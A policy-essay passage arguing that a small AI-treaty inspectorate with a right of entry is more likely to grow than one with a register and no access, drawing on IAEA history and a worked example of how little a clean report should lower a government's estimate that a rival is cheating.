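Friedman adds in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can show whether a state has broken an obligation but cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting one as technology, leaders and relative power change. This applies to strong bodies too, so it is a better reason to doubt that any inspectorate can keep states in an agreement than to oppose starting with a small inspectorate.

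A clean report can give false comfort when the body rarely catches cheats. If a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and the body would catch a cheat only 20 per cent of the time in a given year, a clean report for that year should lower the government's estimate only to about 26 per cent. Ministers may instead treat the report as proof that the rival is complying. The body could guard against this by publishing its detection rate, measured with violations that its members plant on purpose, though some members would dislike the figure.

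The best reply to the critic is the IAEA, which gained stronger powers after Iraq's programme came to light. But the Additional Protocol, which contains those powers, came forty years after the agency's founding and is still optional. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that the planned US-Saudi agreement does not include the protocol. Inspectors can also lose access. As of November 2026, the agency had not had access to Iran's key nuclear sites since before the war of June 2025, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*.

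The IAEA also started with a legal right to send inspectors somewhere, which the forest forum never had. The test ban's preparatory commission has excellent sensors but, after thirty years, still has no power to inspect. Three cases cannot establish a rule, but they suggest that an AI body with a few inspectors and the right to visit one site would be more likely to grow than one with a worldwide register and no right of entry.

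A proper test would compare fields in which governments accepted a weak body with fields in which they held out for a strong one, and count how many had working inspectors twenty years later. Governments probably create bodies where they are already more willing to cooperate, and the test would have to allow for that. Records of the founding negotiations would help, since a weak body is more likely to be a substitute for a stronger one if its keenest supporters are states that oppose inspection. Testing whether a weak body creates false comfort would take different evidence, such as whether governments cut their own intelligence work once the body's reports begin to arrive.

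With AI, members' response to the first unexplained anomaly would probably be more informative than any historical count. The optimists would have their first real evidence if members let inspectors into the building, and the critics would have theirs if members argued about whether the software was reliable and then moved the threshold so that it stopped flagging such sites.
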